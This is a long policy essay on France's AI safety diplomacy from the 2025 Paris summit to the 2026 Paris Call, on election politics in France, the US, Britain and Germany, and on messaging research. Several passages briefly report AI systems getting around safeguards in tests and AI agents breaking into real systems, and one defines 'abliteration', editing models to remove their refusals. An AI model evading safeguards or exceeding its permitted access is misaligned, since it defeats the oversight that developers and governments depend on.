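At the summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, which investors had pledged but not yet spent. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion European investment fund. Macron wanted lighter rules as well as more capital, and said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world".

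The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He and Macron both wanted to speed up AI development, but Macron also wanted Europe to depend less on American companies.

The final declaration is titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". A favourable commentary by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, highlights its passages on jobs, consumer protection, national sovereignty and "avoiding market concentration". One paragraph deals with trust and safety. In the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, which in diplomatic language is weaker than repeating them. The only danger they specifically promise to address in that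 paragraph is the risk to "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content. The summit did not produce the red lines planned in Seoul.

According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the summit's declaration, including China, India and France. The United States and Britain did not sign.

A British spokesperson said the declaration gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". But HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the government agreed with much of the text and signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests the refusal to sign may show that Britain meant to defend what it had begun at Bletchley.

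That interpretation is only partly convincing. Within two weeks, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When it announced the new name, the government cited chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all forms of misuse. Britain was defending the Bletchley agenda on criminals and hostile states more clearly than on AI escaping control. It may also have been reluctant to sign a text that Washington had rejected.

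The American government gave no official reason at the time. Vance's speech suggests that it objected to even a short paragraph on safety, and it probably also disliked the passage on market concentration, since American companies dominate the market. Britain and the United States therefore probably had nearly opposite objections, with London wanting more about security and Washington wanting less regulation of any kind.

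Signing committed China to little because the declaration set no limits on models and required no tests. The text also lists China's World AI Conference among the next international milestones, which suited a government that wanted a larger role in setting the rules. France and China had already published a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024. China's decision to sign and the American decision not to are weak evidence of how either government rated the danger of catastrophe.

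### What critics and defenders made of it

Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that the work begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". He told a columnist for the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to test new systems before release and share the results. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thought France was telling companies that they could do business there without any obligations. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, said the summit looked like a French industry fair.

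MacCarthy, by contrast, welcomed the summit as a chance to push existential risk to the margins for good. He argues that policymakers adopted the conveniently vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. He thinks this drew attention away from the real dangers of advanced models. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said before the summit that talk of existential harm gives policymakers little they can act on now.

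The two sides agree more than their language suggests. MacCarthy considers novices making biological weapons and AI greatly improving cyberattacks to be real dangers. Both could kill huge numbers of people, so he accepts much of what campaigners mean by catastrophic risk and mainly rejects the idea that AI might escape control. Like Tegmark, he wants governments to test models before release.

Even by MacCarthy's own standard, the Paris summit did little to support the case for the change. RUSI's account of the summit reports that companies had to present their safety frameworks, and researchers their work on security threats, at hastily organised events in hotels around the city. Speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, but they also said little about present harms. RUSI's account is sympathetic to the Bletchley agenda, but that sympathy would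 be no reason to invent a neglect of present harms. The best evidence for those who defend the change is the declaration's language on jobs and concentrated power, along with Bouverot's foundation and her environmental coalition. On the summit's main stage, though, investment seems to have displaced both kinds of risk.

### Sovereignty, electricity and a third way

Pouget explained the French position seven months before the summit. Britain and the United States had presented frontier AI as a security problem, and French officials saw that the obvious remedies would favour whoever was already ahead. The AI commission's report gave the example of a Biden administration executive order that required American cloud companies to tell their government when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. The commission considered this a way to slow down foreign AI, spy on competitors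 and strengthen American domination. Pouget points out that the order also imposed reporting duties on American developers, which weakens the accusation.

Pouget places this suspicion in the tradition of Charles de Gaulle, who wanted France to be independent of both superpowers. Macron has often called for a European "third way" between the United States and China, and has promoted openness in AI since at least 2018. Openness suits France because a latecomer can build on models that others publish. It also appeals to the many countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers.

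Electricity is another French advantage. Data centres need huge amounts of it, and nuclear reactors supply most of France's power with very low carbon emissions. This gives France something to offer investors even if its AI models are not the best. Because of those low emissions, Bouverot's plan to rank AI by environmental impact would also have favoured data centres in France.

France could talk to countries that distrusted Washington. Pouget wrote that China and India found it a more reliable and less judgmental partner, and France made India co-chair of the summit. But he warned that France would have to convince others that it was not just protecting its own would-be national champions. He also thought France could not deny the risks, because French public opinion, many experts and the EU's AI Act treated them as serious. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration while playing down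 its contents. Pouget advised France to offer its own way of dealing with the risks, but Macron largely ignored this advice for the next two years.

### Testing models in London and Paris

The British institute tests models itself. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested the capabilities and safeguards of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, with the developers' voluntary agreement. France's Inésia instead relies on existing public bodies, which avoids duplicating expertise. One of those bodies, the national cybersecurity agency, knows far more about protecting French hospitals and power stations than a new institute would.

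The difference may affect what ministers believe. A British minister can hear about a dangerous capability from civil servants who have just tested it. If a French minister hears about it mainly from Anthropic or OpenAI, the warning comes from a competitor of Mistral. Officials who already suspect the motives of American companies have good reason to want test results from another source, and until they get them, they can easily dismiss the warnings.

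### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at 16 months. The delay fits Macron's wish for lighter rules, though Mistral had asked for a longer one.

The Omnibus did little to reduce European attention to catastrophe, because the largest developers still have to assess loss of control. European governments postponed the main rules against present harms a year after the Paris summit, which some had hoped would bring attention back to those harms. The Act's transparency rules did take effect on time, on 2 August 2026.

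### France's G7 presidency

France chaired the G7 in 2026, and one of its stated aims was consensus on AI safety. The G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process around the time its digital ministers met on 29 May. Under this framework, AI developers voluntarily explain how they manage risks.

The G7 leaders met in Évian, on Lake Geneva, from 15 to 17 June. Macron took the unprecedented step of inviting AI executives to a G7 summit. People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral joined the leaders for a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues see this as continuing the strategy of the 2025 Paris summit, where company heads also sat beside heads of government.

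The results on safety were modest. The leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for children, with chatbots that adjust their language to a child's age. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, which the ministers had just updated, in any of their texts. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order inviting American developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models and explicitly ruling out compulsory licences. The French therefore had little chance of a stronger agreement that included the United States.

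### The Paris Call of November 2026

French diplomacy changed in September. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, describes how a group of Western leaders began to plan AI controls without waiting for the United States. Macron discussed regulation with the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland. His government also asked the United Nations Security Council to take up AI and security, and the Council met on the subject on 23 September.

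Two days earlier, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had published a two-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which mentions AI systems that had got around the safeguards in their tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the appeal, calling for compulsory testing and perhaps an international oversight body.

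On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council, which normally deals with military and intelligence matters, to AI. *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026) contrasts this with slow progress in Parliament, where the National Assembly had still not debated a cybersecurity law imposing security duties on French companies, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

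Macron then hosted talks at the Élysée, the presidential palace, on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Afterwards Macron wrote that AI was advancing very quickly and that "this poses real risks to our collective security", as translated in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He wanted independent public tests of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and accountability from developers for what they build.

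The talks produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which differs from the 2025 statement in content and signatories. The table uses the text and signatory list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Statement of February 2025 | Paris Call of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign |
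| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| Companies | Not among the signatories | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and others |
| Dangers in the passages on safety | False and misleading information | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
| What developers promise | Nothing new | To disclose known risks, support outside testing and be able to shut models down |

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day. Germany was not on either list, although the German company Black Forest Labs signed. Google and Meta did not sign. Bengio's LawZero and Ifri, a French institute of international relations, endorsed the text.

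Mistral's signature is notable given Mensch's remarks in Delhi nine months earlier, but the wording is lenient toward companies that publish their models. Developers promise to be able to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes copies that users have downloaded. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", editing a published model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and promise to weigh that danger against the benefits of open models.

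The preamble lists the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting and the September appeal among the earlier work that the signatories are building on. It does not list the Delhi summit or Macron's own 2025 summit, which was supposed to strengthen the Seoul commitments.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris non-profit CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Twenty-one months after the Paris summit was meant to define those limits, a second Paris meeting still had not done so. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country that has set none. Their promise to publish test results in a common format may be more useful. If governments keep it, Inésia could compare British findings with its own and would not have to rely on the companies'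 accounts.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Three weeks later, on 2 December, Macron's office published a second appeal, this time about competitiveness, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026). That evening it announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). By the next morning, eight European groups had agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race" (Euronews, *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate*, 2026), and Macron was again telling Europe to invest faster to keep up with America and China (Euronews, *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA*, 2026).

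These positions are compatible. Testing models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers cost a challenger like Mistral fairly little, and none of them stops it from catching up. A compulsory slowdown would stop it, and the French finance minister had rejected that idea in September as selfish. Macron has accepted the measures against catastrophe that do not interfere with his industrial policy. He has gone further on children, calling in November for a ban on AI that puts them at risk, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), but he has not called for a ban on any frontier model.

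One explanation for the change is that safety stopped being an American project. In 2023 and 2024, French officials saw rules about frontier risk as a way for Washington to protect its lead. By September 2026, the leaders planning new controls saw the United States as the main obstacle, so France could promote both safety and its independence from Washington. The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because Vance had made the American change of mind plain in Macron's presence in February 2025, and France took another 19 months to act on it.

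Events in 2026 probably explain the delay. By the autumn the public had learned that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real systems. Macron said people had "already seen" the risks, which suggests that these incidents mattered to him. Bouverot had objected that there was no evidence, and the incidents provided some, at least for small failures of control. France had its own reasons to think about digital sabotage that autumn, since it accused Iran of a cyberattack in October that disabled refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets and other shops.

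Public opinion is a less likely cause of the change. Two-thirds of the French already wanted a pause in 2023, and Macron spent the next two years moving in the other direction. A deep national attitude to technology is also a less likely cause, because it could not have changed so quickly between one Paris meeting and the next.

Macron's second term ends in May 2027, and he cannot serve a third consecutive one. The Paris Call is not a treaty and France has passed no law to carry it out, so his successor could drop it without Parliament's approval.

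## How political parties and elections have taken up the issue

The French will elect Macron's successor in spring 2027. In an OpinionWay poll, three-quarters of French respondents said they feared a loss of control over AI, yet the leading candidates have mostly discussed AI in relation to civil servants, taxes and independence from American companies. Public fear can change policy through elections only if enough voters care more about AI than about other issues and the candidates offer them different answers.

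### Why a frightened voter may vote on something else

A retired nurse in Lille might think AI may well kill everyone one day, yet vote on her pension because one candidate wants to cut it, another does not, and neither has said much about AI. The winner would learn nothing about her fear from her vote.

In a poll by the American magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, Jain reported. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without giving AI priority. By subtraction, about 2% did both, 4% gave AI priority without thinking extinction likely, and 69% did neither.

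| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction likely | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| Did not call it likely | 40 | 690 | 730 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Only about 20 voters in 1,000 both expected extinction and gave AI priority. The published percentages are rounded, so the true number could be from 10 to 30. Most of those who gave AI priority probably did not think extinction likely, and a candidate who wanted their votes might do better to talk about jobs. The poll came three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so AI may have become a higher priority since.

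Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has spread furthest. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to end the constitutional right to it, but did not show how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 after it did. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter as much to voters.

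The comparison works better for some dangers than others. People can vote in response to losing their jobs to AI, but nobody could vote after an extinction, so voters would have to react to a smaller accident that made extinction seem possible. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were accidents of this kind, but they harmed few people directly.

Parties also have little to disagree about on preventing extinction. In 1963 the American political scientist Donald Stokes introduced the term "valence issues" for matters on which nearly all voters want the same thing, such as honest government. Preventing extinction is one of these issues. Voters therefore have a real choice only if a candidate names something to give up for safety, such as a year of progress or Mistral's chance of catching up with American companies.

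### The French presidential campaign

Seven candidates held the first debate of the campaign on 27 August. Il Foglio's *France and 'courage'* (2026) reports that the employers' federation Medef had invited them. The economy, pensions and public debt dominated, according to Youboox's *Who next?* (2026). Gabriel Attal, a centrist former prime minister, mentioned AI, but as a way to make public administration more efficient (The Connexion's *France 2027 election*).

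In September, representatives of the main French parties debated AI in Marseille. According to *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, in the left-wing magazine Regards, they broadly agreed that AI is an opportunity with risks and that France must invest in it. The left wanted more regulation, while the right wanted to let entrepreneurs work.

Socialist Party leader Olivier Faure made the proposal closest to what safety campaigners want. He suggested treating AI like climate change, with an international scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, regular summits to agree common rules, and an authority to assess the risks of AI systems. Manuel Bompard of La France insoumise, the party of the hard-left candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon, also wanted international regulation. He criticised France for staying out of a United Nations working group that already includes about twenty countries.

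These proposals could cover catastrophic risk, but their supporters usually justify them with more ordinary cases. The magazine argues that because an independent body assesses medicines before anyone can sell them, AI should face a similar examination before a hospital, school or company uses it. That examination would catch a program that misreads X-rays, but it would miss a model that helps someone make a virus at home unless the examiners also tested models before release.

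Mélenchon proposes to "encadrer et réguler" (supervise and regulate) the AI sector. Hadjadji (2026), in *Mélenchon et l'IA*, asked whether this was too modest for a candidate who promises a radical break. The proposal is milder than a pause, which more than half of left-wing voters supported in that month's Politico poll.

#### The debate of 4 December

Five candidates debated AI for nearly two hours on 4 December, 134 days before the first round. The debate took place at the Adopt AI summit, a business gathering in Paris (RTL, *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Mélenchon and the Green leader Marine Tondelier, who had both been at Roland-Garros, did not take part.

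Kagni's account for the parliamentary television channel LCP, *Intelligence artificielle: fonction publique, modèle social, Europe* (2026), describes a long argument about how many civil servants France needs. Marine Le Pen of the far-right Rassemblement national said AI would greatly increase productivity, and that she wanted to make civil servants more efficient without forcing any out. Édouard Philippe, a centre-right former prime minister, replied that the state does not lay off civil servants, but that he wanted somewhat fewer of them.

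Bruno Retailleau, the conservative candidate, called AI "the remedy for bureaucracy" and thought it could save nearly 300,000 posts, roughly one in twenty of France's nearly six million public jobs. Half of the employees affected would move to front-line work, and the state would not replace the other half when they retired. In Marseille, Sarah Knafo of the far-right party Reconquête had earlier said she saw a chance to eliminate 800,000 posts.

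Raphaël Glucksmann, the centre-left candidate, complained that his rivals were returning to their "obsessions from before AI". He wanted to use the time AI saves to give the public better service. He also proposed that AI and robots should help fund the welfare state, which now depends heavily on wage contributions. If a company replaces a hundred employees with software, it stops paying contributions for them, but their pensions still need funding.

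All five presidential candidates wanted France to have "sovereign" AI, but they disagreed about taxing the technology and about the EU's digital rules, according to *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (Loupia, 2026). Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) also reports a clash over how to achieve technological sovereignty and what role Europe should play. The dispute over Europe's role matters for Mistral, which received money from a European Commission fund in September. Le Pen had promised at Roland-Garros to reduce France's contribution to the EU, which would make a jointly funded European effort harder to expand.

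Journalists did not treat catastrophic risk as a main subject of the debate. Kagni's headline lists the civil service, the social model and Europe, RTL's is about public jobs, and Loupia and Euronews summarise the debate in terms of sovereignty and economic upheaval. A candidate may have raised loss of control in passing, but if so, four newsrooms judged other exchanges more important, even though the French president had hosted talks on that danger less than a month earlier.

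The hosts may have influenced which subjects came up, since an employers' federation and a business summit are likely to attract questions about productivity, while a university or defence institute might have asked different ones. The choice of speakers also matters, because the December debate included nobody from the Greens, the party whose politicians have used the word "existential".

### What French politicians mean by "existential"

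David Cormand, a Green member of the European Parliament, told the television channel Public Sénat in October that AI posed an "existential risk" to civilisation and democracy. That description would also include a society whose people survive but no longer govern themselves. Safety researchers would call this existential only if no later generation could restore democracy.

The centrist deputy Erwan Balanant expressed a similar fear without using the word. According to an Assemblée nationale transcript, he told a minister that AI spreads manipulated information and helps foreign interference, and that French democracy will collapse if the quality of public debate does. He called for defending rights and said he was not asking the government to hold back innovation. A politician can therefore see AI as a threat to the survival of democracy and still want France to build it quickly.

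The French nationalist right often describes the risk from AI as a risk to France itself. In a booklet, Debout la France (2025), a small party that opposes transferring power to the EU, presents AI as a choice between submitting to the technology and taking back control of it. The party means control by the French nation over American companies, whereas safety researchers who use the same phrase mean control by people over machines. The party also disputes that only Europe can guarantee sovereignty in AI.

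Philippe's party, Horizons, has expressed a similar fear. In the opening editorial of its special issue *l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Philippe quotes the writer Giuliano da Empoli, who compares Western politicians' submission to technology companies to the Aztecs' submission to the conquistadors. Contributors to the issue include Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired the government's 2024 AI commission.

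Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist, is closest to the Californian debate. In a book he co-wrote, he calls the 2027 presidential election the last chance, because he expects AI to surpass nearly all humans that year and the next president to govern as superintelligence arrives. He wants to dismiss senior officials who do not understand AI. He has described AI as an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity, and he opposes letting it improve itself without control or make decisions without human permission.

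The Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025), which is linked to the Rassemblement national's group in the European Parliament, published a debate between Alexandre and the philosopher Olivier Rey on AI's "civilisational" consequences. In his talk, Alexandre called ChatGPT a tremendous intellectual revolution. He takes superintelligence as seriously as people calling for a pause do, but he mainly concludes that France must adapt faster.

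Alexandre also says some candidates are silent because, although they understand AI well, they do not know how to talk about a subject that frightens people and has no simple answer. That is plausible. If Retailleau promises to save 300,000 posts, voters can later check whether he did, but keeping a promise to prevent superintelligence from escaping control would depend on companies in California and governments in Washington and Beijing.

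### The American midterms

AI was a newly prominent issue in the elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are all present harms that can make voters angry with AI companies even if they have no opinion on superintelligence, which fits Jain's argument that voters respond to what they can see.

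The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well. Such groups can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the best-known industry group, is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action (not the London polling company), which supports stricter rules.

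There are two reasons to be cautious about those results. A Democratic wave would make any group that had mostly backed Democrats look successful, whatever voters thought of AI. Transformer's publisher also receives money from funders of AI safety work, which gives it a reason to notice that side's successes.

By December, members of Congress had put forward more proposals than the French candidates had. Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, both Democrats, each had a bill, and a third, the SAFE AI Act, was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer reported that all three would let the government block dangerous models. President Trump would still have to sign any of them.

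American parties do not divide neatly over AI either. Harris and Trump voters differ on the issue, but Republicans also disagree among themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long-term ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, with nearly all Republicans rejecting a measure the industry wanted. Two months later the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal evaluation of advanced AI systems. Members of the Trump administration, meanwhile, accused people warning about AI of fearmongering.

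### Britain and Germany

Both of Britain's traditional governing parties have taken up catastrophic AI risk. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the institute that tests AI models. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI, and its government kept the institute under a new name. Now that two prime ministers have made warnings about this risk part of Britain's diplomacy, either party would find it awkward to dismiss them as science fiction.

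Labour has not kept its promise of an AI law, and the most important argument in 2026 was within the party. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, and the Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed over whether Parliament could regulate American models without the UK losing access to them.

German parties with different politics have held similar positions on AI. In 2023 the digital ministry, under the liberal Free Democrats, and the economics ministry, under the Greens, jointly supported the proposal to exempt foundation models from binding rules. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats then promised a programme of 100,000 AI chips in their 2025 coalition agreement, and in 2026 their government's digital ministry said that halting AI development was unrealistic. The Free Democrats lost all their seats in the Bundestag in 2025, so the foundation close to them that criticised the extinction warnings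 no longer has allies in the national parliament.

This consensus leaves the many Germans who fear extinction from AI without an obvious party to vote for. But most Germans also see AI mainly as an opportunity, so a party that promised to build more of it would please many of the same people.

### Does sovereignty divide the French parties where safety does not?

French parties divide partly along the same lines as American parties. The left in Marseille asked for more regulation and the right for less, and left-wing voters were the most in favour of a pause. But the difference between voters was small, and Faure and Bompard did not ask for a halt. The French right also has no obvious equivalent of Hawley, a prominent conservative who wants the state to examine the most powerful models.

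Politicians on both the left and the right appeal to sovereignty. In Marseille, Bompard and the conservative Xavier Bertrand both invoked it in favour of data centres, while Faure, who is on the left like Bompard, raised concerns about their environmental impact. Regards points out that the word can mean welcoming American companies to France or trying to do without them. Alexandre Loubet of the Rassemblement national wanted France to specialise where it is strong, for example in robotics, whereas Bompard stressed public investment and economic planning.

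The candidates therefore agree that France should be sovereign but disagree about how to achieve this. They also agree that AI has risks, but few have proposed difficult measures to reduce the catastrophic ones. On both subjects, agreement on the goal makes the hard choices less visible. Journalists and rivals press candidates on sovereignty but not on catastrophic risk, because sovereignty involves money, taxes and the EU, which French parties have argued about for decades.

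It is also harder for outside groups to make AI an election issue in France, because French law has barred companies from funding election campaigns since 1995. Neither the AI industry nor a company like Anthropic can spend millions on a few chosen races. The presidential election is also a single national contest in which AI competes for attention with pensions and debt, whereas American campaigners could concentrate on a local ballot measure about a data centre.

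Party politics cannot explain why French officials were calmer than British ones in 2023 and 2024, because human extinction was not a leading election issue in any of the four countries, despite public worry. It better explains why Macron could change course in 2026 with little help or resistance from the parties. The next French president will have similar freedom unless an accident before the first round of the election gives voters a reason to ask about AI risk.

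## What the differences mean for building coalitions

French voters fear AI catastrophe about as much as Americans do, but the candidates to succeed Macron have promised little about it. Campaigners who want governments to act therefore need allies, and most potential allies care more about something else, such as jobs, children or independence from American companies. Allies at home can bring votes and money, movements abroad can make a demand harder to dismiss as a local obsession, and governments can turn the demand into rules. The most promising demands are ones that several groups support for different reasons, such as independent audits of AI models. But an audit law could easily satisfy all of those groups without addressing the danger of catastrophe.

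### Allies at home

Trade unions have members, money and negotiating experience, while safety campaigners know more about AI than most unions do. An alliance would give campaigners influence on the French left, and give unions technical help and the testimony of insiders such as Jacob Coxon. But a union can get what it wants without making frontier models any safer, for example by winning a hospital's promise not to replace radiographers with software. And an AI system that always obeyed its owners could still put union members out of work.

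Child-protection groups appeal to voters of every party. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and create a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The partnership gives the governor expertise on a popular cause and the institute a conservative ally. The alliance has limits, because the form is suited to reporting a chatbot that encouraged a child to hurt himself, not an AI agent that broke out of a test.

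Many writers and musicians object that AI companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. Some artists worry about more than copyright, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt have backed a ban on superintelligence. But if AI companies agreed to pay for the work they use, many artists would have little reason to keep campaigning. They would also gain a financial interest in the success of the companies that safety campaigners want to restrain.

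### Which messages move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which arguments about AI would make Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed the messages to 1,063 people online.

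Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. Having to choose stops people from calling everything important, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message picked as most compelling 1,300 times and least compelling 600 times would score (1,300 − 600) / 3,500 = 0.2.

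Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well, even among people without children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, coming last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus would be a catastrophe, so the results are stronger evidence against warning of extinction than against warning of catastrophe in general.

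Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay less attention to dangers they have not experienced. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced opinion in the United States. They answer that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

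The test's scores are also relative, so one theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. Three messages cannot fully represent a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. Respondents picked messages on a screen and did not have to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so jobs, the highest-scoring theme, may produce less political action than its score suggests. However, the researchers accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail.

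### Whether the results apply in Europe

The message test covered only Americans. The closest evidence for Europe is Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic, a non-profit that tries to involve the public in AI policy, employs Trippenbach and Scala, whose account of the survey gives combined results for the five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

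Seismic also looked for people who might take action. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and software sorted them into 20 groups of people with similar views. One group, the "World Guardians", tends to be older, wealthier and socially progressive. Its members vote and sign petitions, and they worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. They also worry about AI making decisions in war, so they may be more open to warnings of catastrophe than most people. With about 2,000 respondents per country, an average group would have only around 100 French members, too few to describe with confidence.

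YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that fear of job losses is common in Europe too. But people who expect job losses in general may not fear for their own job. University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes sharp divisions over AI and job security in eight countries, including Britain and Germany. Trippenbach and colleagues cite an EU survey in which over 60% of Europeans had a positive view of AI and robots at work. Employment protection is generally stronger in Europe than in the United States, so a message about dismissal may frighten a French employee less than an American one. French unions might do better to campaign on who decides how an employer uses AI.

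### Whether September 2026 changed the answer

Coxon's resignation seems to contradict the message test because the warning spread so widely, but attention is easier to get than action. Trippenbach and colleagues accepted that the 2023 extinction statement attracted a great deal of attention, but found that few people searched for "AI extinction" afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

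AI had also become a more important issue before Coxon resigned. In the 15-country survey that GZERO Media reported in June 2026, AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Seismic's survey a year earlier asked a different question, so comparing the two does not show how much more important AI had become.

Officials and lawyers reacted faster than voters. Within two weeks, leaders of 21 countries had called for compulsory testing. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argued that the company leaders' warnings required urgent international legal work. But when American candidates campaigned that autumn, they talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots, much as the message test would have predicted. The test therefore still looks like a reasonable guide to what moves voters, although nobody seems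 to have repeated it since September. It is a poor guide to governments, which respond to security incidents and to one another.

### Three strategies and an objection

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise. They compare AI with environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They argue that if enough parents, workers and patients demand action, politicians will set up bodies that can later deal with catastrophic risks as well.

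The Future of Life Institute has put catastrophe first in its campaigning, most clearly in its statement against superintelligence. The best argument for this approach is that people who know what the danger is can judge whether a law would reduce it. It is also more honest than talking about jobs while mainly fearing extinction, which campaigners would have trouble explaining to a journalist. In France, where officials already suspect hidden motives behind American warnings, that kind of exposure could do lasting damage.

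The main objection to starting with everyday harms is that people tend to get only the policy they ask for. For example, governments that wanted cleaner city air required catalytic converters on cars. These remove much of the poison from exhaust fumes but do nothing to reduce carbon dioxide, so clean-air campaigns did not also stop climate change. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that AI campaigns might similarly stop at age limits for chatbots, and say that campaigners would have to link each success deliberately to wider reform.

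Joining the two concerns through shared demands avoids some of these problems, but the demands differ in how well they do it.

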